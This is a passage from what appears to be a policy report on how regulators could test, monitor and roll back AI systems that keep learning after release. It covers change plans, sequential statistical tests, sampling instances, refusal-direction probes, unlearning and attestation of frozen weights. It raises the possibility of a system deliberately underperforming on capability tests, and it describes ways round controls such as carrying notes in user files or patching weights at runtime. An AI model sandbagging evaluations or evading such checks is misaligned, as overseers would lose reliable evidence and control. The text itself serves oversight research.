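*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). More than half of the 28 were in radiology. According to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*, Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University studied the years 2023 to 2025 and also found that most manufacturers of AI devices do not use these plans, which they called a missed opportunity.

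By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers generally lock these devices once they are on the market, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that most use fixed algorithms. Neither paper identifies an authorised device that learns continuously in use, though neither rules one out. The FDA's experience is therefore evidence about planned retraining, which is closer to Cursor's releases than to CodeBot.

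That experience does not extend to general models either. As of April 2026, the FDA had authorised no medical device based on generative AI, the kind of AI that writes text or makes images. Guerrieri listed open questions about plans for such devices, the first being how specific the planned changes could be, given the nature of the technology. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA, in a 2026 discussion paper, suggested manufacturers could rerun benchmarks on a modified device and asked how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises another AI.

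*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats change plans as central to regulating self-improving medical agents. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. They point out that a plan covers only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and that manufacturers using such plans elsewhere, including in the United States, have found them only as flexible as the regulator will accept. The FDA's preference for a few specific, testable changes supports their doubts. A developer can commit in advance to retraining on the same kind of scan, but it can't list what a million programmers will teach CodeBot.

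### Europe's exemption for planned learning

The EU's AI Act has a similar effect through an exemption. Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn, including changes in its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at the time of the conformity assessment.

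Schnurr reads this as covering systems that learn from their users, provided that they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* observes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. Schnurr notes that a provider can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that first assessment. The maker of a hiring system might write that overall accuracy may vary between 80% and 95%, and the system could then stay within the plan even if it became much less accurate for older applicants. A narrower plan would set limits for each group but require more frequent reassessment.

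There is little practical experience to settle such questions. Freyer and colleagues report that the postponed high-risk rules apply to medical devices only from August 2028. Afdideh and colleagues write that no EU law yet sets up a procedure equivalent to the FDA's. The European Commission proposed one for medical devices in December 2025. Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but think it leaves open-ended learning unresolved.

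The European Union has chosen stricter scrutiny for machines. Its Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from January 2027. It requires an outside body, not just the manufacturer, to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that rely on machine learning, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. A system that stops a robot arm when somebody comes too close could be one such component. It would be sensible for a superintelligence ban to require outside assessment too, since a developer has an incentive to set a broad range of permitted learning for its own system.

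The phrase "self-evolving behaviour" is less worth copying. The regulation doesn't define it, and Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it also covers models frozen after training, because they acquired their behaviour by learning. Intertek sells compliance services and would benefit from a broad reading. Still, if that reading prevailed, the phrase would no longer distinguish a system that keeps learning from one that has stopped.

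### An approved update that upsets other systems

A change plan for one system can work as intended and still cause problems in other systems. In Schnurr's hospital example, an update to the surgical risk estimates disrupts the alarms. The vendor's change plan already covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. The estimates also feed a system that suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and a fourth system uses the alarm system's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges. All four systems come from different vendors.

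The vendors of the anaesthetic and alarm systems validated their products with the old estimates. Suppose the update lowers an 80-year-old's estimated risk of death from 6% to 4%, and the alarm system applies its tightest thresholds only above 5%. The new estimate may well be more accurate, but the alarm system will now take longer to alert a nurse. Nobody has checked whether that is safe, and the delay also affects the bed-planning system.

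The FDA's impact assessment might not detect this, because it covers the effects of a change on the rest of the same device, and other companies make the other three systems.

Two learning systems might each stay inside an approved range while a product that combines them exceeds the ban's capability limit. For instance, one might plan well but write poor code until the other learns to write the code for it. The regulator would need to approve a range for the combined product, or at least require a new test of the combination when any part of it changes. Retesting is expensive if the parts change every few hours.

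### Testing every update

A plan doesn't need to predict what a system will learn if it specifies a test that each update must pass. Afdideh and colleagues built software that applies such tests whenever a medical model is retrained. They tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and set aside data from 4,067 patients as a permanent test set.

The software rejected any version that caught fewer than 65% of sepsis cases. It sent a version to clinicians for review if the detection rate fell more than 1.5 percentage points below the original's 72.3%. Data from another hospital contaminated the training set for the seventh update, which caught 70.2% of cases and went to review. The researchers added 25,000 corrupted records for the tenth update, which caught only 42.8%, and the software rejected it.

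The area under the ROC curve, a common overall measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.922 for the original to 0.912 for the version that missed more than half of the sepsis cases. A plan that used only this measure might have allowed the update. The researchers staged these failures and chose the thresholds as illustrations, so the experiment confirms that the rules work as written. How well they would work against unplanned failures in a hospital is still unknown.

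#### Allowing for luck

Fixed thresholds alone guarantee nothing, because a bad update can pass by luck. A high-confidence test makes an explicit allowance for luck. Suppose the plan limits a device's error rate to 5%, and the manufacturer finds an error rate of *p̂* in *n* test cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the chance that the true error rate exceeds

*p̂* + √(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*))

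is at most *δ*. With 10,000 cases and *δ* = 1%, the allowance is 1.5 percentage points, so the manufacturer may release the update only if it finds errors in no more than about 3.5% of cases.

A system that keeps learning needs many such tests, and a bad update could pass any of them by luck. At Composer's pace, a company would run about 1,750 tests a year. If every update were bad, a 1% chance of error per test could let 17 of them through. The company can keep the chance of any bad release during the year below 1% by dividing that 1% among all the tests. The allowance then grows to only 2.5 points.

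The test data are a bigger expense. If the company used the same cases every time, the system could gradually adapt to them, even if it learned only which updates had passed. To use new cases for every test, the company would need 17.5 million a year, each with a known correct answer.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops long-run guarantees for an AI analyst that judges one study after another while its decision procedure keeps changing. The guarantees limit how often the analyst wrongly takes a consequential step, such as declaring one medicine equivalent to another. The analyst needs evidence before it takes such a step, and it can pass a case to a human expert.

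A regulator could treat updates the same way, presuming that each one puts the system outside its approved range until the developer shows otherwise. China's medical device regulator starts from the opposite presumption. It counts retraining on new data as a minor change unless the device's performance differs from that of the last registered version by a statistically significant amount, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Small tests rarely find a significant difference even when a real one exists, so this rule favours manufacturers that test less.

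#### What the guarantee assumes

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent test cases, and the result applies to real use only if the test cases resemble real ones. Somebody must also know the correct answers, and the system must not have already learned from the cases. Finally, the system must stay unchanged after the test until the next one. This rules out learning from each conversation as it happens, though a developer could collect the changes, test them together and release them as one update. Changes to stored memory would also have to be tested before release.

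The formula uses only the answers, so it doesn't depend on the size of the system. Researchers' demonstrations have been much more modest. Afdideh and colleagues ran their checks, with fixed thresholds, on a random forest, which is a collection of simple decision trees, and on convolutional networks that outline brain tumours in scans. Both are far smaller and narrower than a chatbot. Fan and colleagues used hidden practice problems to check edits to a model with 27 billion weights, but only over a handful of sessions and without a long-run guarantee.

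### Why a guarantee in advance is harder

Testing each update gives a regulator no information about future updates. To approve a range of learning once and then let the system learn freely, the regulator would need a bound on the system's behaviour in every state it could reach within that range.

One approach is to keep the weights within a distance *r* of the approved ones. If moving the weights that far can change any output by at most *Kr*, then a small enough *r* keeps the outputs of every permitted version close to those of the approved version, whatever it learns from. But if each layer of a 48-layer network could double a small disturbance, *K* could be as large as 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. Most real changes have much smaller effects, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and a region small enough to do so would allow almost no useful learning.

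A regulator cannot assume that a small change to the weights has a small effect, as GPT-6 Astra's repair of a Qwen model showed. A limit on changes to the weights would also not cover anything the system learns through stored memory.

Pacchiardi and colleagues, in a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, considered whether a provider could use bounds of this kind to qualify for the AI Act's exemption. The provider would calculate how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change its model, and ensure before release that the model would still comply after a change of that size. The researchers knew of no technique for doing this and doubted that anybody would develop one soon. They explained that deep learning generally offers no guarantee of how a model will adapt to new data before it has seen the data.

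Their doubt applies to promises about future learning, not to tests of an update that already exists, so a plan based on such tests is more credible than one based on a region of weights. The experiments they propose would measure how much training usually changes a model. That would help a regulator decide how often to test, but the typical change is a poor substitute for the maximum when the goal is to prevent a rare, large change.

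### A ceiling instead of a floor

The FDA's plans work because a medical device has a stated purpose and a measurable error rate. A sepsis model's predictions, for example, can be checked against whether patients had sepsis, and the plan has to keep the model from becoming less accurate. Under a superintelligence ban, the plan would have to keep a general system from becoming too capable across most kinds of mental work.

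A sepsis model that does badly for any reason fails its test, and the manufacturer has to find out why, whereas a general system that does badly on a test of ability passes. Refusals stored in memory, clumsy agent software and deliberate underperformance would all help it stay inside the approved range. Hoeffding's inequality would still hold, but it would only bound the system's success rate on such tasks under test conditions, which may be well below what it could achieve with better tools or more effort.

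A regulator can allow for this with a margin, but the margin is likely to be large. Suppose the capability limit is a score of 65% on a set of difficult tasks, and a skilled team can usually get 12 points more out of CodeBot than the standard test shows. Difficult tasks are slow to write and mark, so the test has 200 of them instead of 10,000. For a 1% risk on each update, the allowance for luck is then 10.7 points, and CodeBot may keep an update only if it scores below about 42. Holding the risk to 1% over all 1,750 updates would take an allowance of 17.4 points and lower the ceiling to about 36. Both ceilings assume that the 12-point gap stays the same as CodeBot learns, which the team would have to check from time to time. Evidence from copies that learned in a sandbox could help set the margin.

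Approving changes in advance is also harder when a system has no stated purpose. The FDA can reject a planned change because it takes a device beyond its intended use. Cursor Tab's purpose is narrow enough for a similar rule. Its plan could allow better predictions and prohibit any update that improves the model at, say, chemistry. A general assistant has no such limit, because its developer sells it for whatever customers want to do. Its plan could hardly list every permitted improvement, and a list of prohibited ones would omit any that nobody had thought of.

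Change plans therefore work well for narrow products but only partly for general ones. For a general system, a regulator can approve the *procedure* in advance, including what the system may learn from, who tests each update, what score blocks a release and what happens after a failure. It can't approve the outcome of the learning, because nobody can yet establish its limits. The developer wouldn't have to file a new application for every update, but each update would still need testing. Such a plan wouldn't help a company that wanted its general assistant to learn from each conversation immediately, without testing.

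## Monitoring the running system and reversing what it learned

When a system learns from each conversation immediately, nobody can test an update before users receive it. A regulator has to check the running system from time to time and undo the learning if it has gone too far. If each user has a separate instance, evaluators can test only some instances, and only occasionally.

### One round of monitoring

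Suppose a company hosts a million instances of an office assistant, each with its own stored memory and slightly different weights. Every week, evaluators choose a sample of instances, most of them at random and some because they have changed unusually fast.

For each chosen instance, they copy the weights, stored memory and context at the same moment, along with the software around the model. They disconnect the copy from the customer's email and bank account and give it simulated ones, so it can't pay a real invoice during a test. Then they switch off learning on the copy, while the customer's own instance carries on as usual. The copy can read its memory but can't add to it, so the last task tests the same system as the first.

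The evaluators test the copy against the capability limit, preferably with its refusals removed, and give the approved version the same tasks on the same day. The instance is legal if the copy's score is within the limit. The approved version is frozen and should score about the same every week, so if its score shifts noticeably, the test itself has changed.

If a language model grades a test, its provider can update the model and change the grading without anyone noticing. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-graded answers and having the model regularly regrade some of them. Because the answers stay the same, any shift in their grades must come from the grader. When Li switched the grader from one version of Google's Gemini to another, a set of 200 answers revealed the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. A set of 50, regraded less often,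 revealed it in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

The response depends on the result:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Well below the limit | Let the instance continue and delete the copy |
| Close to the limit, or uncertain | Pause learning on the customer's instance and run a larger test |
| Above the limit | Suspend the instance, keep its state as evidence and restore an earlier version |

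Pausing an assistant's learning is much milder than suspending the assistant, because the customer can keep using it as it is. A forecasting monitor could also trigger the pause automatically.

The evaluators use a copy because the customer's own instance could learn from the test. It might get better at passing tests, and difficult tasks could teach it the skills the evaluators are checking for. Deleting the copy prevents both, as long as the company keeps the test conversations out of any data it uses for later updates.

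### How repeated tests produce false alarms

CodeBot is easier to monitor than the office assistant, because all its users share one set of weights. Suppose evaluators test it every week, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that it has crossed the limit. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

Testing more often produces more false alarms. Li studied a common way of monitoring a grader, in which software compares recent scores with a baseline after every new answer and raises an alarm at the 5% significance level. It raised alarms on 75% of the streams in one dataset and 67% in the other, although nothing had changed. When Li introduced a change, some of the alarms came before it.

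Evaluators could divide the 5% among all the tests in a year, as a developer can when it tests every update. But they would have to fix the number of tests in advance and couldn't add one when a result looked suspicious. With an anytime-valid test, they can look at the evidence after every task and stop whenever they like, and the chance of a false alarm stays below the chosen level.

The method works like a series of bets against the claim that CodeBot is legal. Suppose the limit is a success rate of 65% on a large set of tasks, and the evaluators want to detect a rise to 75%. They start with a stake *M* of 1. For each randomly chosen task that CodeBot solves, they multiply *M* by 0.75/0.65, or about 1.15. For each failure, they multiply it by 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71. If CodeBot is exactly at the limit, the average multiplier is

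0.65 × (0.75/0.65) + 0.35 × (0.25/0.35) = 1,

so the bet is fair. If CodeBot is below the limit, the evaluators lose on average. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) calls a multiplier of this kind an e-value, meaning a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the claim under test is true.

Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how lucky such a gambler can be. If *M* starts at 1 and *α* is the acceptable risk of a false alarm, then

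P(*M* ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*.

With *α* = 5%, the evaluators raise the alarm when *M* reaches 20. A legal CodeBot has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering it, even if the tests continue for decades. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses the same inequality to guarantee a low rate of false alarms.

#### The cost in delay

If CodeBot's true success rate is 75%, the logarithm of *M* grows by about 0.023 per task, so *M* takes about 130 tasks to reach 20, or about three weeks at 40 tasks a week. A single test of about 62 tasks, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm, would catch the rise half the time. Smaller rises take much longer to detect. At a true rate of 70%, even a bet designed for that rate needs about 530 tasks, or about 13 weeks.

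Experiments also show this loss of sensitivity. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) reports an anytime-valid test that raised false alarms in 1.3% of runs on one dataset, below the permitted 5%, but was less sensitive than a test without the guarantee. Li's anytime-valid test raised false alarms on about 3% of unchanged streams. On one dataset, it needed a median of roughly 500 further items to detect the new Gemini version, but only 120 to detect a large artificial shift.

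A long period of good behaviour causes a different kind of delay. If CodeBot solves only 50% of the tasks for a year, the evaluators keep losing their bets and *M* becomes tiny. If CodeBot then jumps to 75%, *M* will take more than four years to reach 20. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes a remedy called an e-detector, which is designed to detect a change that begins at an unknown time. In one version, the evaluators start a new bet every week and add up the value of all the bets.

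With the alarm set at a total of 1,000, this version would catch the jump in about seven weeks. Its guarantee is weaker, though, because a system that complies with the ban will eventually trigger a false alarm, on average after at least 1,000 weeks, or 19 years. That is a good tradeoff for a single product. But evaluators who monitored a million instances this way could get about 1,000 false alarms a week, so an alarm should lead to a second, independent test before anyone loses their assistant.

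### Finding one instance among a million

Fully testing every instance would be too expensive, so evaluators have to sample. If 3,000 instances have crossed the limit, a random sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 100 have crossed, the chance falls to about 10%.

Sampling works better if evaluators group instances by the kind of work they do and keep a separate running total for each group. Li tested whether a monitor that pooled answers on all topics could detect a drop in quality confined to one topic. It never did, even when the expensive grader checked 30% of the answers. A monitor that kept a separate total for each topic detected the drop at the same sampling rates. Instances that help chemists could likewise make large gains that barely change the average for all customers.

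Evaluators could run a cheap test on every instance to decide which ones need the expensive test, but they should also give the expensive test to some instances at random, because the cheap one can miss problems. In Li's experiments, a cheap grader scored every answer and a better one, at eight times the price, checked a sample. This cost about 64% as much as using the better grader throughout. A version that cost 21% as much missed most of the drops in quality. Li had chosen drops that the cheap grader couldn't detect, and rules that used its scores to decide what to check either checked nearly everything or found nothing.

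Companies also run monitors that read a system's answers or its written reasoning as it works. These monitors need regular adjustment if the system keeps learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a monitor tuned to the released version may raise alarms about tasks the system has since learned to handle, and may miss kinds of failure that appear only later.

None of this reaches instances on people's own computers unless the owners cooperate.

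### Checking the mechanism instead of the behaviour

Barez proposes looking inside the network after each update. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every batch of updates instead of trying thousands of prompts. They might also notice damage to these features before the model's behaviour changed. Barez presents this as a research gap because most existing methods describe a model that stays fixed.

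One candidate for such a feature is the "refusal direction". Researchers record a model's hidden states at one layer while it reads harmful prompts and then harmless ones, and subtract the averages:

*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

In many models, removing the part of the hidden states along *r* nearly eliminates refusals. After an update, researchers can recalculate *r* and measure its cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 if the two point the same way.

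Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, did this while training two open models on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Averaged over all six task orders, the training raised the share of harmful requests the models carried out from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B.

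The researchers also tried to protect the models by mixing 500 extra prompts into each task. In one version, the model learned from example answers that refused the harmful prompts and helped with the harmless ones. In another, it learned to match the original model's output scores on those prompts. A third version combined the two. The table shows the results for Mistral, averaged over three orders of the tasks.

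| Version of Mistral | Similarity of refusal direction to the original | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 52.1% |
| Harmless tasks only | 0.74 | 69.6% |
| With model answers | 0.72 | 1.0% |
| With matching to the original | 0.98 | 46.7% |
| With both | 0.96 | 7.1% |

A monitor that tracked only the refusal direction could hardly distinguish the most dangerous version from the safest. One possible reason is that this measurement misses other ways of refusing. Llama apparently had one after it trained on the model answers, since removing its current refusal direction eliminated only 6% of its refusals, compared with 71% after it trained to match the original.

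*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that internal measurements did follow behaviour when models were given deliberately harmful training. Across five models, the probability of beginning an answer with a refusal fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. Internal directions related to harmfulness turned by 54.4° on average, but by only 20.4° with a defence that preserved refusals. Measuring these directions may therefore be better at catching an attack than at catching slow erosion from ordinary work.

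The size of a change to the weights is a poor guide too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two models, one that finished pre-training on ordinary web text and one that finished on material about safety. Later training changed both models' weights by about the same amount, but the web-text model lost more of its refusals. A refusal-direction test didn't cleanly separate the two either. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) looks for a pattern in the weight changes instead of measuring their size. The researchers trained matched pairs of models on the same harmful prompts, one to comply and the other to refuse, to check that the pattern reflects what a model learns to do and not merely what it reads.

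Barez's 50 features might also need regular replacement. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked the circuit, or set of connected components, that produces refusals in Llama-3-8B as the model went through safety training. The overlap between circuits at consecutive checkpoints, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit, fell from 1.00 to 0.78. At 0.78, two circuits of 100 components each would share about 88. So a checklist made at release could go out of date even while a model was learning to refuse more reliably.

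Model diffing searches for new features without needing a list of what to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states down into a small number of active features. Researchers train the autoencoder on the original model, then adapt it in stages to the new training data and the updated model. Features that appear only when the updated model reads the new data probably come from the update. But the results depend on the autoencoder's breakdown, which may not accurately reflect what the model computes.

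A more basic limitation is that these studies concern refusal, which is a propensity, while a superintelligence ban concerns capability. None of them identifies a mechanism for general ability that an inspector could monitor as it grew. The internal measurements could still give evaluators a hint about whether a system with a low score can't do the task or is refusing to.

### Logs and personal memories

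Barez also proposes that developers keep detailed logs of what a model learns after release. For CodeBot, each entry could record which sessions contributed to an update, which weights changed and how the new version performed. For a system with stored memory, each entry could record when the system wrote a note, which session the note came from and which later notes drew on it.

If the company also keeps old checkpoints, evaluators can work out when CodeBot crossed the limit. Suppose it saved one a week for 26 weeks and CodeBot improved steadily. The evaluators test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the crossing and repeat, which takes about five tests. A saved checkpoint doesn't change, so they can give it as many tasks as they need for a precise result. That would narrow down the date of the crossing, which the imprecise monthly tests in the earlier example left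 uncertain by several months. For a model of 27 billion weights, 26 checkpoints take up about 1.4 terabytes, which is cheap to store for one shared model but not for a million separate ones.

Logs and memories also contain private information about people. An office assistant's notes might mention an employee's illness or a planned redundancy. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend memory that people can read, because it makes the system's learning more transparent, but readable notes also reveal more private information to an inspector.

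A capability test doesn't usually require anybody to read the notes. The copy can use its own memory while software grades the answers inside the company's data centre, and the evaluators receive only the scores. Keeping the answers there matters because the office assistants that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested sometimes revealed stored information they should have kept private. A person needs to look for the cause only when a copy exceeds the limit, and a law could require that the reason for opening the memory be recorded and the customer notified.

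Deletion is harder to reconcile with logging. If a customer erases a note but the log keeps its text, the note still exists, yet without that text evaluators may never find out how the instance crossed the limit. A log could keep the dates and the links between notes permanently but delete the notes' contents after a few months, unless an investigation has begun.

### Evaluators inside the company

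A regulator needs access to the instances before it can sample them. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. The outline includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

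Hashim and colleagues report that the evaluators would test models before companies deploy them, whether internally or to the public. This would cover systems that a company uses only in-house, which audits of public products could miss. But a system that keeps learning can change after the test, so the final text should also let evaluators copy and test running instances.

The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. An earlier draft from June 2026 would have required large developers to hire licensed organisations for ongoing assessments. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. The audits would have taken place twice a year, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. A system that crosses the limit at a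 random time between six-monthly audits would run for three months on average before an auditor tested it. Evaluators who work at the company could test it every week and would already know its logs and software.

Independence is a problem for both arrangements. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors that the companies choose. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Government evaluators don't depend on the company for their pay, but after years in its offices they may come to share its views, so the agency should rotate them.

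The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. The scheme it reviewed lets a company release its model if the government doesn't finish its evaluation by a deadline, and the report warns that this scheme would be only as strong as the agency's staff and tools. Weekly monitoring would require more of both than one test per release. Evaluators could begin with the few most capable systems and audit narrow or much weaker ones periodically.

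Timing may matter more than the choice of evaluator. Hashim and colleagues write that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but that most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a dangerous system but might have little evidence of its own about which systems were dangerous. A White House body called the SI Force has separately told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

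### Restoring an earlier version

Once evaluators confirm that a system is above the limit, the most reliable remedy is to restore a version they know is below it. For CodeBot, the company restores an earlier checkpoint. For an office assistant, the company has to restore the weights and the stored memory together, because older weights with newer notes could put the system back over the limit.

Restoration discards useful learning too, so customers lose more when detection is slow. If the evaluators need 13 weeks to confirm that CodeBot has slightly exceeded the limit, customers lose at least 13 weeks of learning. After restoration, CodeBot still has the same users and update mechanism, so it will probably cross the limit again unless the company changes what it learns from or stops it from learning.

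The company could use its log to repeat the lost learning without the sessions that caused the trouble. This works for a system that learns from fixed texts, though it requires nearly as much computation as the original training. The method is less suitable for a system like Cursor Tab, because users accepted or rejected the suggestions of a particular version, and a model that had skipped some of its training would have made different suggestions.

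Deleting a memory file is easier, but the assistant may have copied a lesson from it into later notes or built a program on it. If the company trains the weights on the assistant's conversations, the weights may also contain the lesson. The log would help evaluators find the related notes. They should then test a copy of the assistant without any of those notes to confirm that its score has fallen.

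### Removing one ability from the weights

Unlearning tries to remove a particular piece of knowledge or skill while leaving the rest of the model intact. In a simple version, the developer trains the model to do badly on the unwanted material and well on everything else, by minimising

*L*(keep) − *λL*(forget),

where *L* is the model's error and *λ* sets how hard the training pushes against the unwanted material. The model's answers then suggest that the knowledge is gone, but it may only have become harder to bring out.

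*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested unlearning methods by retraining models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on *other* forgotten facts, which they couldn't have worked out from the ones in the retraining. These facts came from pre-training. The results also suggest that facts learned in later fine-tuning are easier to remove, which is mildly encouraging for systems that learn in use.

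A more thorough method is to train a second network to imitate the model after unlearning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that the visible behaviour carries over to the second network while the hidden ability mostly does not. When the second network started as a heavily scrambled copy of the model, it resisted relearning as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted material. But this took 60% to 80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch, and the tests used small language and arithmetic tasks. For most operators, restoring a checkpoint would take far less computation.

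Under a ban, training a system to refuse is no substitute for removing an ability, because the ability remains. It can also make the system less useful. Training Mistral on the example answers that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used raised its refusal rate on harmless requests that looked dangerous from 13.0% to 66.4%.

A regulator who accepts unlearning as a remedy should therefore require a relearning test, in which evaluators briefly retrain a copy of the system on related material and check whether the ability returns. The evaluators would need to know which ability to look for. If CodeBot crossed the limit by learning to exploit one kind of software flaw, the developer can collect material on that flaw and try to remove the skill. But if it crossed because it became slightly better at planning, writing and mathematics all at once, nobody can identify what to remove, and the developer has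 to go back to an earlier version.

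## Requiring systems to stop learning after release

If a developer may have to return a system to an earlier version anyway, a regulator could require the developer to keep it at the approved version from the start. The changes this rule would prevent depend on which parts of the system must match the approved version. Two parts of a system's state persist after a session ends, its weights *θ* and its stored memory *m*, and four possible rules treat them differently.

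| Rule | Weights | Stored memory |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights, free memory | Stay as approved | Changes without limit |
| Frozen weights, wiped or capped memory | Stay as approved | Starts each session empty, or stays within a set size or form |
| Approved batches | Change only when the regulator approves a new version | The same |
| Learning budget | Change freely until the budget runs out | The same |

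### How much each rule still allows

Freezing the weights while letting memory change would require almost no change from the industry, because most products already work this way. But it wouldn't keep the certificate valid. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the coding agent stopped refusing nearly half of the malicious requests it had once refused, even though its weights were fixed throughout. CodeBot could likewise learn to exploit software flaws by building up a skill library, and an inspector couldn't detect this by checking its weights.

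Wiping the memory after each session closes that route. Every session then starts from the state that evaluators tested, so this is the only one of the rules that produces a fully frozen system. The regulator would also have to limit the length of a session, because a company could otherwise avoid the wipe by never ending one.

A wipe doesn't erase the user's own files, though. A coding assistant can leave a comment in a project explaining how it solved a problem, then read it the next morning. A regulator could forbid developers to design products that rely on such notes, but it can hardly forbid an assistant to read the files it is working on.

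A cap on memory is a compromise, and capping only its size works poorly. A 100-word piece of advice takes up about 600 bytes, so even a 4-kilobyte allowance holds six, and one might be enough to defeat the cap's purpose. Limiting the form of the memory is more promising. The system could store a customer's name, language and preferred units in fixed fields, but no free text or programs. Evaluators could test the possible settings before release, and customers would keep some personalisation.

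Learning in batches is close to what developers do today when they replace one frozen version with the next. Under a batch rule, the regulator would have to approve each version before anyone used it, whereas a predetermined change plan lets the developer release any update that passes the agreed tests. If a batch closes every *T* weeks and the review takes *R* weeks, a user's correction takes an average of *T*/2 + *R* weeks to reach the product, or six weeks if *T* and *R* are both four.

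The harm to online reinforcement learning would go beyond this delay, because each round of training requires a new release. Cursor's Composer now gets about 1,750 rounds a year and would get at most 13 if releases were limited to one every four weeks. Cursor could train for longer on each batch, but as training went on, the model would be learning from users' reactions to an increasingly outdated version of itself.

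A learning budget allows a system to learn immediately, up to a stated amount such as 200 sessions or 1,000 updates. The approval then expires, and the operator must submit the system for a new test or restore the approved version. This resembles the limit on accumulated experience that Pacchiardi and colleagues call "gated adaptation". Barez similarly wants evaluations to have a "validity horizon".

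This rule makes the certificate a prediction that the system will stay below the capability limit until the budget runs out. The prediction's accuracy depends on the forecasts and direct estimates behind it, and the number of sessions is a poor measure of risk when a single memory file could push the system over the limit. The budget also has to be tied to the notes and weights rather than the instance, because otherwise a user could copy the old notes into a new instance and start again with a full budget.

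### Checking that nothing has changed

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 32-byte fingerprint, even from the 54 gigabytes of weights in a 27-billion-parameter model. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The regulator records the hash *H*(*θ*₀) when it approves the weights. If an inspector later computes *H*(*θ*ₜ) and gets a different result, the file has changed.

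A hash check works well for catching small edits that matter. GPT-6 Astra's repair of the Qwen model changed so few weights that a measure of distance might not flag it, but the hash would not match. However, harmless changes also cause a mismatch. Saving the same weights in a different file format produces a new hash, so the regulator would have to approve each format separately.

A hash also reveals a change only after somebody has made it. In Fan and colleagues' self-editing sessions, an inspector who hashed the running model would have found a match until somebody put the edited copy into service.

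A matching file on a disk doesn't prove that the company is running it. Hardware attestation is meant to show what is actually running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip, and trusted code on the machine hashes the software and weights as it loads them. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes. The signature shows that the reply came from a genuine chip, and the random number prevents the company from reusing an earlier reply.

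Attestation also has to cover the software that runs the model. A program could load the approved weights and then apply a small file of changes for each customer, or adjust the weights in the chip's memory while it reads a contract, and the original file would still match the approved one. The approved program therefore has to treat the weights as read-only and reject any additions. Inspectors also need to know about all of a company's chips, because the company could show them one compliant server and run something else on another. A freeze would benefit from the kind of chip tracking in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

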